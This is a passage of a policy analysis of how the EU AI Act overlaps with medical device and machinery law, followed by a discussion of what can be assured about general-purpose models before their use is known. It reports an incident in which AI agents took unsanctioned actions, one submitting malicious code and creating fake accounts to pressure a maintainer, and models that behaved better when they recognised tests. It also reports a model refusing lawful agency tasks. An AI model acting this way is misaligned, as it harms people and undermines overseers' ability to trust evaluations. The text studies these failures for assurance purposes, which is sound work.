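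The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The limits on Claude's military use were purely contractual, so Anthropic couldn't have enforced them by switching anything off. But a commander might hesitate if nobody had agreed whether a partly automated defence counted as "lethal autonomous warfare".

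Limits can also be built into the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A ministry should therefore read the usage policy before it builds on a model, and count how often the model refuses lawful tasks in testing.

Changing suppliers later is slow. The Pentagon gave its units up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Constantin reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September. The tests of Claude provide little evidence of how its replacements behave, so the Pentagon has to test those models for each task as well.

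## When EU AI law and product law cover the same product

A company that builds AI into a medical device or a toy often has to follow both the EU's AI Act and an older product law. Annex I of the Act lists these product laws in two sections, A and B, and a law's section determines how the Act's high-risk requirements apply to the product.

### Section A and Section B

The high-risk rules apply to AI in these products only if the AI is a listed product in its own right or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an assessment by an outside body.

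Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and radio equipment. For these products, the Act's requirements apply directly. The manufacturer follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product law, and that assessment also covers the Act's requirements. For example, a notified body that examines a device's clinical evidence would also examine how the manufacturer checked its training data for bias.

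Section B includes the laws on vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment. The Act's requirements on risk management, data, oversight and accuracy don't apply directly to these products. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws so that the European Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. In the opening case, the supplier of the hospital's triage tool would have to meet Article 15 on accuracy, while the carmaker would only have to meet whatever accuracy requirement the Commission eventually adds to the vehicle rules.

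### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Many industry groups wanted all these products in Section B. The European Parliament voted for this on 26 March 2026, according to *Q&A* (2026), a defence of the plan by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. In May, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to move only machinery. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

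Machinery was moved on stricter terms than those for aircraft. The Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation the Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the Act. For aircraft, the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements "into account", and it has no deadline.

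The machinery list leaves out the Act's duties for deployers, such as a factory that runs an AI-controlled robot. The German Trade Union Confederation had warned that workers beside such machines would lose the Act's protection. The new requirements for manufacturers address part of that concern, but the factory's own duties would probably have to come from workplace safety law.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. This can take an AI feature of a larger product out of the high-risk rules. The change doesn't help a company whose medical device is itself AI software.

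The main dates are now:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on following the Act together with Section A laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts that limit duplicate requirements for Section A products |
| 2 December 2027 | Start of the high-risk rules for listed uses such as credit scoring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product-law notified bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
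| 2 August 2028 | Start of the high-risk rules for Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |

A company that sells the first unit of a design before the rules start can generally keep selling new units without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. This spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before August 2028 and then leave the model unchanged. That could be bad for patients if retraining would have made the device more accurate.

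### The equivalence test in Article 2(13)

For products that stay in Section A, the Omnibus created a way to remove duplicate requirements one at a time. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit a requirement in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 of the Act on two conditions:

1. The product law has a requirement that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the Act's.
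2. The limitation doesn't reduce the overall level of protection that the Act provides.

Article 17 of the Act sets quality management rules. If device law already has equally strict rules on, for example, handling complaints, the Commission could exempt device makers from that part of Article 17. But if device law has no counterpart to Article 10's requirement to examine training data for bias, the first condition is not met and the requirement stays.

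Article 9, on risk management, is harder because it covers fundamental rights as well as the injuries covered by ISO 14971. The first condition uses the word "or", so a manufacturer could argue that equal protection of health is enough. The second condition should defeat that argument, since patients would lose protection against discrimination. The Commission could still limit the health and safety part of Article 9 and keep the rest, because the test applies only to the extent that the protection is equivalent.

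The Commission must adopt the limitations as delegated acts by 2 August 2027. (Some summaries of the draft called them implementing acts.) Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by three more. If the Commission adopted the acts on the deadline, manufacturers would have six to nine months to adjust before the high-risk rules start. Until the acts are final, manufacturers have to plan for the full set of requirements, since they apparently can't apply the test themselves.

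### A diagnostic device under both laws

Suppose a company makes software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans. EU device law requires a notified body to assess this software, so it is also a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

The company can combine much of the paperwork. The consumer organisation BEUC and groups representing doctors, pharmacists and hospitals list many of the options in their open letter to the Commission, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026).

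| Task | What the company can combine | What the AI Act still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file | One risk management process | Risks to fundamental rights, and AI hazards such as bias |
| Quality system | One system, with the Act's procedures built into the existing one | Procedures that the device system lacks, for example on managing data |
| Technical documentation | One set of documents | Details of the training data, logging and human oversight |
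| Assessment | One procedure and one declaration of conformity | Evidence that the notified body is competent in AI |
| Monitoring after sale | One monitoring system | Checks that the software still meets the Act's requirements |
| Incident reports | Reports of harm to health, through the existing device system | Reports of serious breaches of fundamental rights |

DIGITALEUROPE argues that the risk file can't satisfy both laws. In its account, the AI Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while device law allows a risk that the clinical benefit justifies.

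This seems overstated. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a stroke, the software might miss 8 of them and raise 45 false alarms at one setting, and miss 3 and raise 180 at a more sensitive one. The company could avoid all misses by flagging every scan, which is technically feasible but would make the software useless. It therefore has to weigh missed strokes against false alarms under either law, and Article 9 also allows residual risks that the company judges acceptable. One analysis could support both files, though the company may have to explain it differently in each, showing for device law that the benefit justifies the remaining risk and for the Act that no feasible design would reduce the risk further.

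Incident reports are easier to separate. If the software misses a stroke and the patient is harmed, the company reports this through the device system. The software might instead keep rejecting scans of people with a tremor, who then have to travel to another hospital. If nobody is injured, this may never be reported through the device system, but the pattern could amount to unlawful discrimination and require a report under the Act.

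The Act places other duties on the hospital. As the deployer, it must have competent staff oversee a high-risk system and must monitor how the system works, whereas device law applies mostly to manufacturers. BEUC says deployers' duties have no basis in the device rules, so the company can't fulfil them by adding to its own file.

Updates can also cause trouble, because device law uses the term "significant change" while the Act uses "substantial modification". DIGITALEUROPE points out that the same update might count under one law but not the other. The company needs to check each release against both definitions, including releases planned in advance.

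The AI Board, which brings together the member states on the AI Act, and the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group have issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on applying the two laws. BEUC cites it as evidence that coordination works. But the guidance predates the Omnibus, so a manufacturer can't rely on it for the new equivalence test.

### Finding a notified body

The combined assessment works only if one notified body can cover both laws. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate from the notified bodies' association that about 20 of the 44 medical device bodies plan to seek designation under the AI Act. If only those 20 assessed AI devices, each would have on average 2.2 times as many to assess as if all 44 did. A manufacturer whose current body isn't designated under the AI Act would have to hire a second body or switch to one that covers both laws.

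The Omnibus makes designation easier. If the product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment covering both the Act and the product law. A body that already works under several Section A laws has to apply for AI Act designation only once.

Designation also depends on the type of AI. Image-processing software and generative AI systems, for instance, have separate designation codes, so a body could be qualified to assess the stroke software but not a triage assistant built on a language model.

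Existing product-law bodies can assess AI systems for now if their independence and competence, among other things, have been checked against the Act's criteria. It is less clear how long they can keep doing so. The Omnibus describes this in its recitals, the explanatory part, as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the device rules start. But the operative article sets only a deadline for these bodies to apply for designation. A manufacturer should ask what its notified body will be allowed to do in the summer of 2028, particularly if the body has applied and is still waiting for a decision.

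### Three quality system standards

A manufacturer would prefer to build its quality system once, to a standard that satisfies both laws. None of the three best-known candidates is designed to do that:

| Standard | What it is for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management for medical devices | Written for devices, not for the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI across an organisation | A European standard since March 2026, but it doesn't cover all of Article 17 |
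| prEN 18286 | Quality management for the AI Act | Still a draft in March 2025, with a vote then forecast for 29 July 2026 |

The forecast for prEN 18286 comes from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that build or use AI. The new standard is meant to supplement ISO/IEC 42001 by covering the product and the risks that the Act addresses. If the company releases a new version of its stroke software, for example, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would mainly check whether it followed its own AI procedures. Under prEN 18286, the auditor should focus more on whether those procedures ensure that the new version complies with the Act.

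The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and the product laws together. The request must come "without undue delay", but the law sets no date. The joint standards should build on standards the EU has already cited in its Official Journal for each law, so the AI Act standards have to come first.

That leaves little time, because most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed expected to need about 12 months to comply with a single standard. A joint standard would have to be ready by about August 2027 to help them by August 2028. It would also be a good place to set the sector-specific limits that Bisconti and Galisai propose, such as a minimum sensitivity for stroke detection, but agreeing on those would take more time.

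Without a cited standard, manufacturers have no presumption of conformity. With that presumption, the European Commission explains, the authorities would have to prove that a product does not comply. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use that option only if standards or Commission specifications cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. If standards are late, a company could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment that it would otherwise not need.

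### Where the €600,000 comes from

The best-known figure for the cost of double coverage comes from *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE's press release on the May agreement. It says moving machinery to Section B saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year.

An earlier letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), explains most of the calculation. It starts with €319,000 in initial costs for a small firm with a high-risk AI system, a figure it attributes to the Commission's impact assessment. It then lists costs from the Kilian study that the earlier estimate didn't fully include: about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. DIGITALEUROPE doesn't show the sum, but the first three amounts add up to €619,000.

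Kilian and colleagues asked companies what they expected to spend on complying with the AI Act, and the certification figure came from one medical technology company. Their estimates don't separate work that a product law already required from new work, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from duplicated work.

Manufacturers may also have already paid some of the cost. The think tank CEPS, which helped write the cost study for the Commission's impact assessment, put the cost of an entirely new quality system at €193,000 to €330,000 in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It stressed that only a company without a quality system would pay all of that. Makers of medical devices already need one. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left this cost out of the impact assessment because most companies making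 AI already had such systems. It is therefore unclear what the €319,000 covers.

The claim also conflicts with DIGITALEUROPE's own Q&A defending the plan, in which it insists that all the high-risk obligations remain and only the procedure changes. If so, a machinery maker still has to examine its data, test its system and employ people who understand the rules. The move could save €600,000 only if nearly all of that work were duplication. If a quarter of it were duplication, the saving would be €150,000, which is still a lot for a firm with 50 employees.

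DIGITALEUROPE also estimates the burden at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers, or about €14,000 each. But its figures for a single small firm, €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards, come to about €1.2 million over the same period. At that rate, €31 billion would pay for about 26,000 firms, roughly 1% of the total, so the two estimates are compatible only if very few manufacturers bear the full cost.

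### The dispute over medical devices

The case for a single procedure doesn't depend on these figures. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on research with companies, found that they struggled most with overlapping EU laws, not with the AI Act itself. These overlaps included the combination of the Act with the rules for medical devices and machinery. Experienced healthcare firms told Kilian and colleagues that they had trouble fitting the Act to the device rules, although some established firms expected to meet the deadlines.

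When the EU last overhauled its device rules, replacing the old directives with the present regulations, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%, according to DIGITALEUROPE. Such delays can also harm patients if a useful device reaches them a year late or its maker launches elsewhere first.

The Omnibus addresses each of the three main complaints in the Q&A. Article 2(13) can remove overlapping requirements, the simpler designation process may produce more notified bodies, and joint standards could reconcile the definitions. All three depend on unfinished work by the Commission, the notified bodies and the standards organisations, so it is too early to know whether they will be enough.

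Consumer and patient groups argue that a move to Section B would remove protection along with the duplication. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) calls the sector laws "ill-equipped to address AI-related risks". TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the testing industry, found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A had no requirements specific to AI. Another group from that industry predicted a regulatory gap of 5 to 10 years while the Commission wrote new requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replies that the Commission would add the missing requirements through delegated acts, which are faster to adopt than new laws. It also argues that testing companies earn money from mandatory assessments, though its own members would save money without them.

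DIGITALEUROPE also argues that nobody complains about inconsistent AI rules for cars and aircraft, which have always been in Section B. This is weak evidence, because the EU has not yet written most of those rules. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say only that the sector laws will incorporate the Act's requirements "in due course".

The dispute continues in a separate reform of the device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 and which would move medical devices to Section B after all. BEUC and its co-signatories want lawmakers to delete that part, and a draft opinion from Parliament's consumer protection committee also rejects it. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's overall proposal. In late September,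 TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a statement from the German inspection industry, warned EU health ministers against taking devices out of the Act.

If devices do move, the effect will depend largely on whether they get the machinery terms or the aircraft terms. The machinery terms include a deadline and a duty to match the Act's level of protection, so the maker of the stroke software might do nearly the same work under a single law. Under the aircraft terms, the Commission would only have to take the Act's requirements into account, and the check for bias could end up much weaker or arrive years later. Either way, lawmakers would have to find another place for the hospital's duties.

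## What can be established about a general-purpose model before its use is known

Device law and most other sector rules start from a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The AI Act defines it as a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can build into many kinds of system. The developer therefore has to test the model before most of its uses exist. US bank supervisors avoided the problem by leaving generative AI out of their guidance on models.

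An acceptance criterion is hard to set before a model's use is known because it needs a task, a range of inputs and a consequence for each kind of error. In the earlier example of two banks with the same credit model, the same forecasting error cost one bank forty times as much as the other. With a general-purpose model, the error rate would also vary by use, since payment instructions don't look much like letters to customers.

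### The argument that safety belongs to the system

The case against assuring a model by itself comes from older work in safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety emerges from how the parts of a system interact, so nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve. Accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the legs produced a normal, brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines.

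Leveson's method starts from the losses people want to avoid. Engineers then work out who or what controls each part of the system, and when each control action would be unsafe. In the hospital, giving a seriously ill patient a low priority is unsafe if no nurse will check the patient again for four hours. Testing the model can't show how often nurses check patients again.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies this tradition to general-purpose models. A hazard has no definite probability or severity until someone describes the setting, so Khlaaf calls evaluating these models without one "intractable". Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the *operational design domain* from automated driving,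 where it describes the conditions a function is designed for. For AI, it would cover the application, the people involved, the data and interfaces, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake. Each intended use would get its own risk assessment.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary work email, because the malicious part is the web page it links to. A model that sees only the request for an email can't tell which kind it is writing, so it could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails at all.

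Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.
2. Whether an output causes harm depends on facts outside the model, such as who receives it and what they do next.
3. People who test a model before its use is known lack those facts, and so does the model.
4. Therefore no test of the model alone can show that it is safe.

The first premise is standard in safety engineering, but many AI researchers call a model "safe" if it does what people intend. Khlaaf objects that this confuses safety with meeting a requirement, since a system can do what its owner wanted and still injure someone else.

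The second premise is true of most outputs, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual imagery of children is harmful however it is used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same group. They originally included intimate images made without consent, then corrected themselves because a model can't determine whether the person pictured agreed. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to block all intimate images, since users would lose much less from that than from a block on writing emails.

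The third premise is the weakest. A developer usually knows at least one setting well, its own chatbot. It can also reason from the worst case. If skilled testers with good tools can't get a model to do something, a less skilled criminal probably can't either. And the phishing example assumes that the model sees only the email. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has plenty of evidence that it is helping with phishing. But an attacker can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces, so the premise still holds for careful attackers.

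Tests of a model can show that it is dangerous, or that it lacks an ability some harm would require, but they can't show that it is safe in a hospital ward. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for much of this. They see some use in work on the model, and they want adversarial testing to serve as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

### What travels with the model

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The strongest reason for working on the model is that every system built on it inherits its capabilities and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, no single application reveals them. The bank's payment agent and the hospital's triage assistant might both contain the knowledge needed to break into a power company's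 computers, but neither buyer would discover this by testing payments or triage.

Testing once is also cheaper. If a thorough test of hacking ability costs $1 million and 500 companies build on the model, one shared test saves up to $499 million. The developer is also better informed, since it has the training records and can test a version without safeguards. But it has a reason not to test too thoroughly. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, if a developer finds a misuse it can't prevent, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use that way. They want outsiders with better incentives to lead the testing.

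Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is more durable than evidence that it can't. If testers show that a model has a dangerous capability, the finding stays true of that version for as long as a copy exists. A finding that the model lacks the capability depends on the testers' prompts, tools and patience, and a better technique can overturn it without any change to the model.

Records of the **training data** also remain accurate for a given version of the model. They would resolve the bank validators' doubt about whether the model had seen published fraud cases in training, but they are weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones.

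An audit of the **security of the weights** (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) can establish how good the developer's defences are on the day of the audit. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so any claim that relied on those filters does not cover the stolen copy.

**Failure tendencies** are also properties of the model, but how often the failures occur depends on the circumstances. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

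The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A questionnaire about ethics would therefore have been a misleading guide to its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, so the attack rate for one version doesn't apply to the next. They also remarked more often that they were in a test, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. The original test ran with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so it doesn't show how often the model would attack when used by ordinary customers.

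### The Code of Practice, system cards and safety cases

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what a developer should establish about a model before anyone knows its uses. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

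Under that chapter, developers assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, test the model, and send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release. Developers can assess these risks early because the risks are much the same whether the eventual buyer is a bank or a hospital. But under the Code, testers should give the model tools like those that likely misusers and expected customers would have, so the tests still take some account of how the model will be used.

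For its most capable models, a developer normally has to update the report at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. Six months is a useful rough limit on the age of such evidence. A hospital relying on a two-year-old report would be using evidence the regulator already considers out of date.

None of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They cite an argument that the Code will still become a worldwide baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

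Developers also publish *system cards*, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with non-novel weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

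These judgements help determine which safeguards a model needs. Each applies to only one model, so a result for Opus 5.5 isn't evidence about its successor.

A frontier safety case turns such test results into an explicit argument that the model is safe, as a carmaker's safety case does for a car. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that the model can be trusted not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems assess it as safe.

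*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for the argument from inability, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer lists routes to harm, such as a novice attacking critical infrastructure, and breaks each into the tasks the attacker would need help with. It then tests the model on stand-ins for those tasks. If the model fails them even with good tools and prompts, the developer can argue that it wouldn't help much with a real attack. The argument depends on how complete the list of routes is and how closely the stand-ins resemble the real tasks.

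It also stops working once the model becomes capable enough. The developer then has to rely mainly on safeguards, such as filters, identity checks and people who watch for suspicious accounts. Many of these are part of the developer's online service, so a company that runs the weights on its own computers may not have them. As models improve, assurance therefore has to depend less on the model alone and more on how the developer supplies it.

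### The Bean trial

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on whether tests of a model predict what happens when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. For each, they agreed on the right level of care on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they based it on.

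The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. People in this control group mostly used a search engine or went straight to sites such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions directly, 60 times per scenario.

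| | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 34.5% at most | 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 44.2% at most | About 43% |

The 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people who used a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The difference between the two groups on the level of care could easily be due to chance.

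On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

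Users also had trouble picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A buyer who compared the three models by their own scores would have learned little about which one helped people most:

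| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when tested alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per user's final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

A different model did best in each row. The differences in the last two rows are small, and some may be due to chance. But the model that did worst when tested alone mentioned the right conditions most often in conversation, and its users seem to have made the least use of them.

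Two common substitutes for human testing also predicted users' results poorly. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of human users. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

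The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 to read about an imaginary patient. Someone with a real headache knows more about it and has a better reason to keep asking questions. Naming a condition also matters less than getting to the right place for treatment. The gap between the models alone and people using them was about 13 percentage points for choosing the right place, compared with about 60 for naming conditions.

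Part of the gap arises because written scenarios give the model a patient history that someone else has already taken, and taking the history is much of the work of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

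Narayanan and Kapoor put people's reliance on flawed medical advice outside the scope of their argument and thought that studying models made sense there. The trial suggests that they conceded too much, because the models' own scores were a poor guide to the outcome even with no attacker and an honest user.

### Other users and newer models

Medical training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76%, and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

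A model's errors can also make its users less accurate. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions without knowing that the model would be wrong on some of them. As the title indicates, the model helped overall but also led physicians to trust it when it was wrong. Testing the model alone could measure its error rate, but not the share of errors that doctors would catch.

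Two studies by a group at the Technical University of Berlin support the same conclusion for the public. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, found that a good symptom checker raised laypeople's accuracy in choosing care from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model left it almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after). This makes it less likely that no tool could have helped the participants in Bean's trial, since a tool designed for one purpose helped similar users with a similar decision.

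In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, the Berlin group tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real cases, making 9,900 assessments in total. Marvin Kopka, who led the study, told HealthCapital in *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* that near-perfect exam results don't mean reliable advice for patients. Because there were so many versions, a hospital that validated "ChatGPT" once would have had to decide repeatedly whether its results still applied.

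Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models they tested are now several generations old. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models. A Chinese trial with 6,360 participants compared the language model DeepSeek with a search engine. It finished in July 2025, according to a copy of its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Its results don't appear to be out yet, and they will also be for older models.

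Newer models might well do better, for example by asking more questions before they answer, so the 34.5% shouldn't be used as an estimate for a current model. The trial still shows that nobody could have predicted the human results from the models' scores, and only a new trial can show whether that has changed.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test, without human users, of the consumer health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to cases written by clinicians, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

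*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested similar cases on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Average accuracy rose from 63.6% with exam-style questions to 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them, although the researchers also changed the models' background instructions. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 gave the right advice in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. So a model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the test format, even when no users are involved.

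### Benchmarks and a test from biology

Benchmarks outside medicine can be weak too. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 29 experts examined the *construct validity* of 445 language model benchmarks, meaning whether each test measures the ability it claims to measure. Many benchmarks set out to measure something loosely defined, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but scored a much narrower task. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This matters because a score of 90% on 500 questions could be off by nearly three points, which can be enough to reverse a ranking.

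Language models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help novices do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group of 77 could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the model group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

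As in the medical trial, strong test scores didn't lead to better results for the people using the models. But so few people finished that the figures are compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. On one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

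The two trials have different consequences for assurance. A developer can reasonably restrict a dangerous capability on the basis of a model test alone, because if the score overstates how much the model helps novices with dangerous work, the developer adds safeguards it didn't need. A hospital needs more than a model test before it trusts a useful capability, because if the score overstates how much the model helps patients, people may stay at home when they should be in hospital.

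Adam Mahdi, one of the medical trial's researchers, compares the testing that AI systems need to clinical trials for new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026). The comparison fits well because a clinical trial also tests a medicine for a particular illness in a particular group of patients, and a drug that passes its trial for one illness or group may be useless or harmful for another.

### Which claims can be assured, and where

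The table groups the main claims by what someone has to examine to support them. It does not cover how a company that builds on the model can reuse the first two groups.

| What has to be examined | Claim | Evidence | When the evidence lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | This version can carry out a particular dangerous task | One confirmed success | Never, for that version |
| The model alone | Particular documents were in its training data | The developer's training records | When the developer trains a new version |
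| The model under stated conditions | It can't carry out a particular dangerous task | Failure in the hands of skilled testers, with their tools and budget on record | When someone finds a better technique, adds tools or retrains it |
| The model under stated conditions | It answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly | Repeated tests with the format and settings on record | When the version, format or settings change |
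| The model under stated conditions | It rarely attacks outside systems during its work | Realistic tests, with a check for whether the model recognises them as tests | When the version, permissions or safeguards change |
| The model and its developer | The weights are secure against a stated kind of attacker | An audit of the developer's defences | When the defences or the attackers' methods change |
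| The model and the developer's service | Safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptable | Attempts to get past the filters and monitoring | When someone gets past them or runs the model elsewhere |
| The deployed system | Patients or staff decide better with it than without it | A trial with people like the intended users | When the model, the users or their instructions change |
| The deployed system | It misses few enough urgent patients | Results from wards like the hospital's own | When the model, the patients or the procedures change |
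| The deployed system | A wrong output won't make the car dangerous | Hazard analysis and tests in the vehicle | When the model, the vehicle or its permitted commands change |
| The deployed system | The bank stops wrong payments before the money leaves | Wrong payments fed into a test copy of the whole system | When the model, the limits or the review process change |
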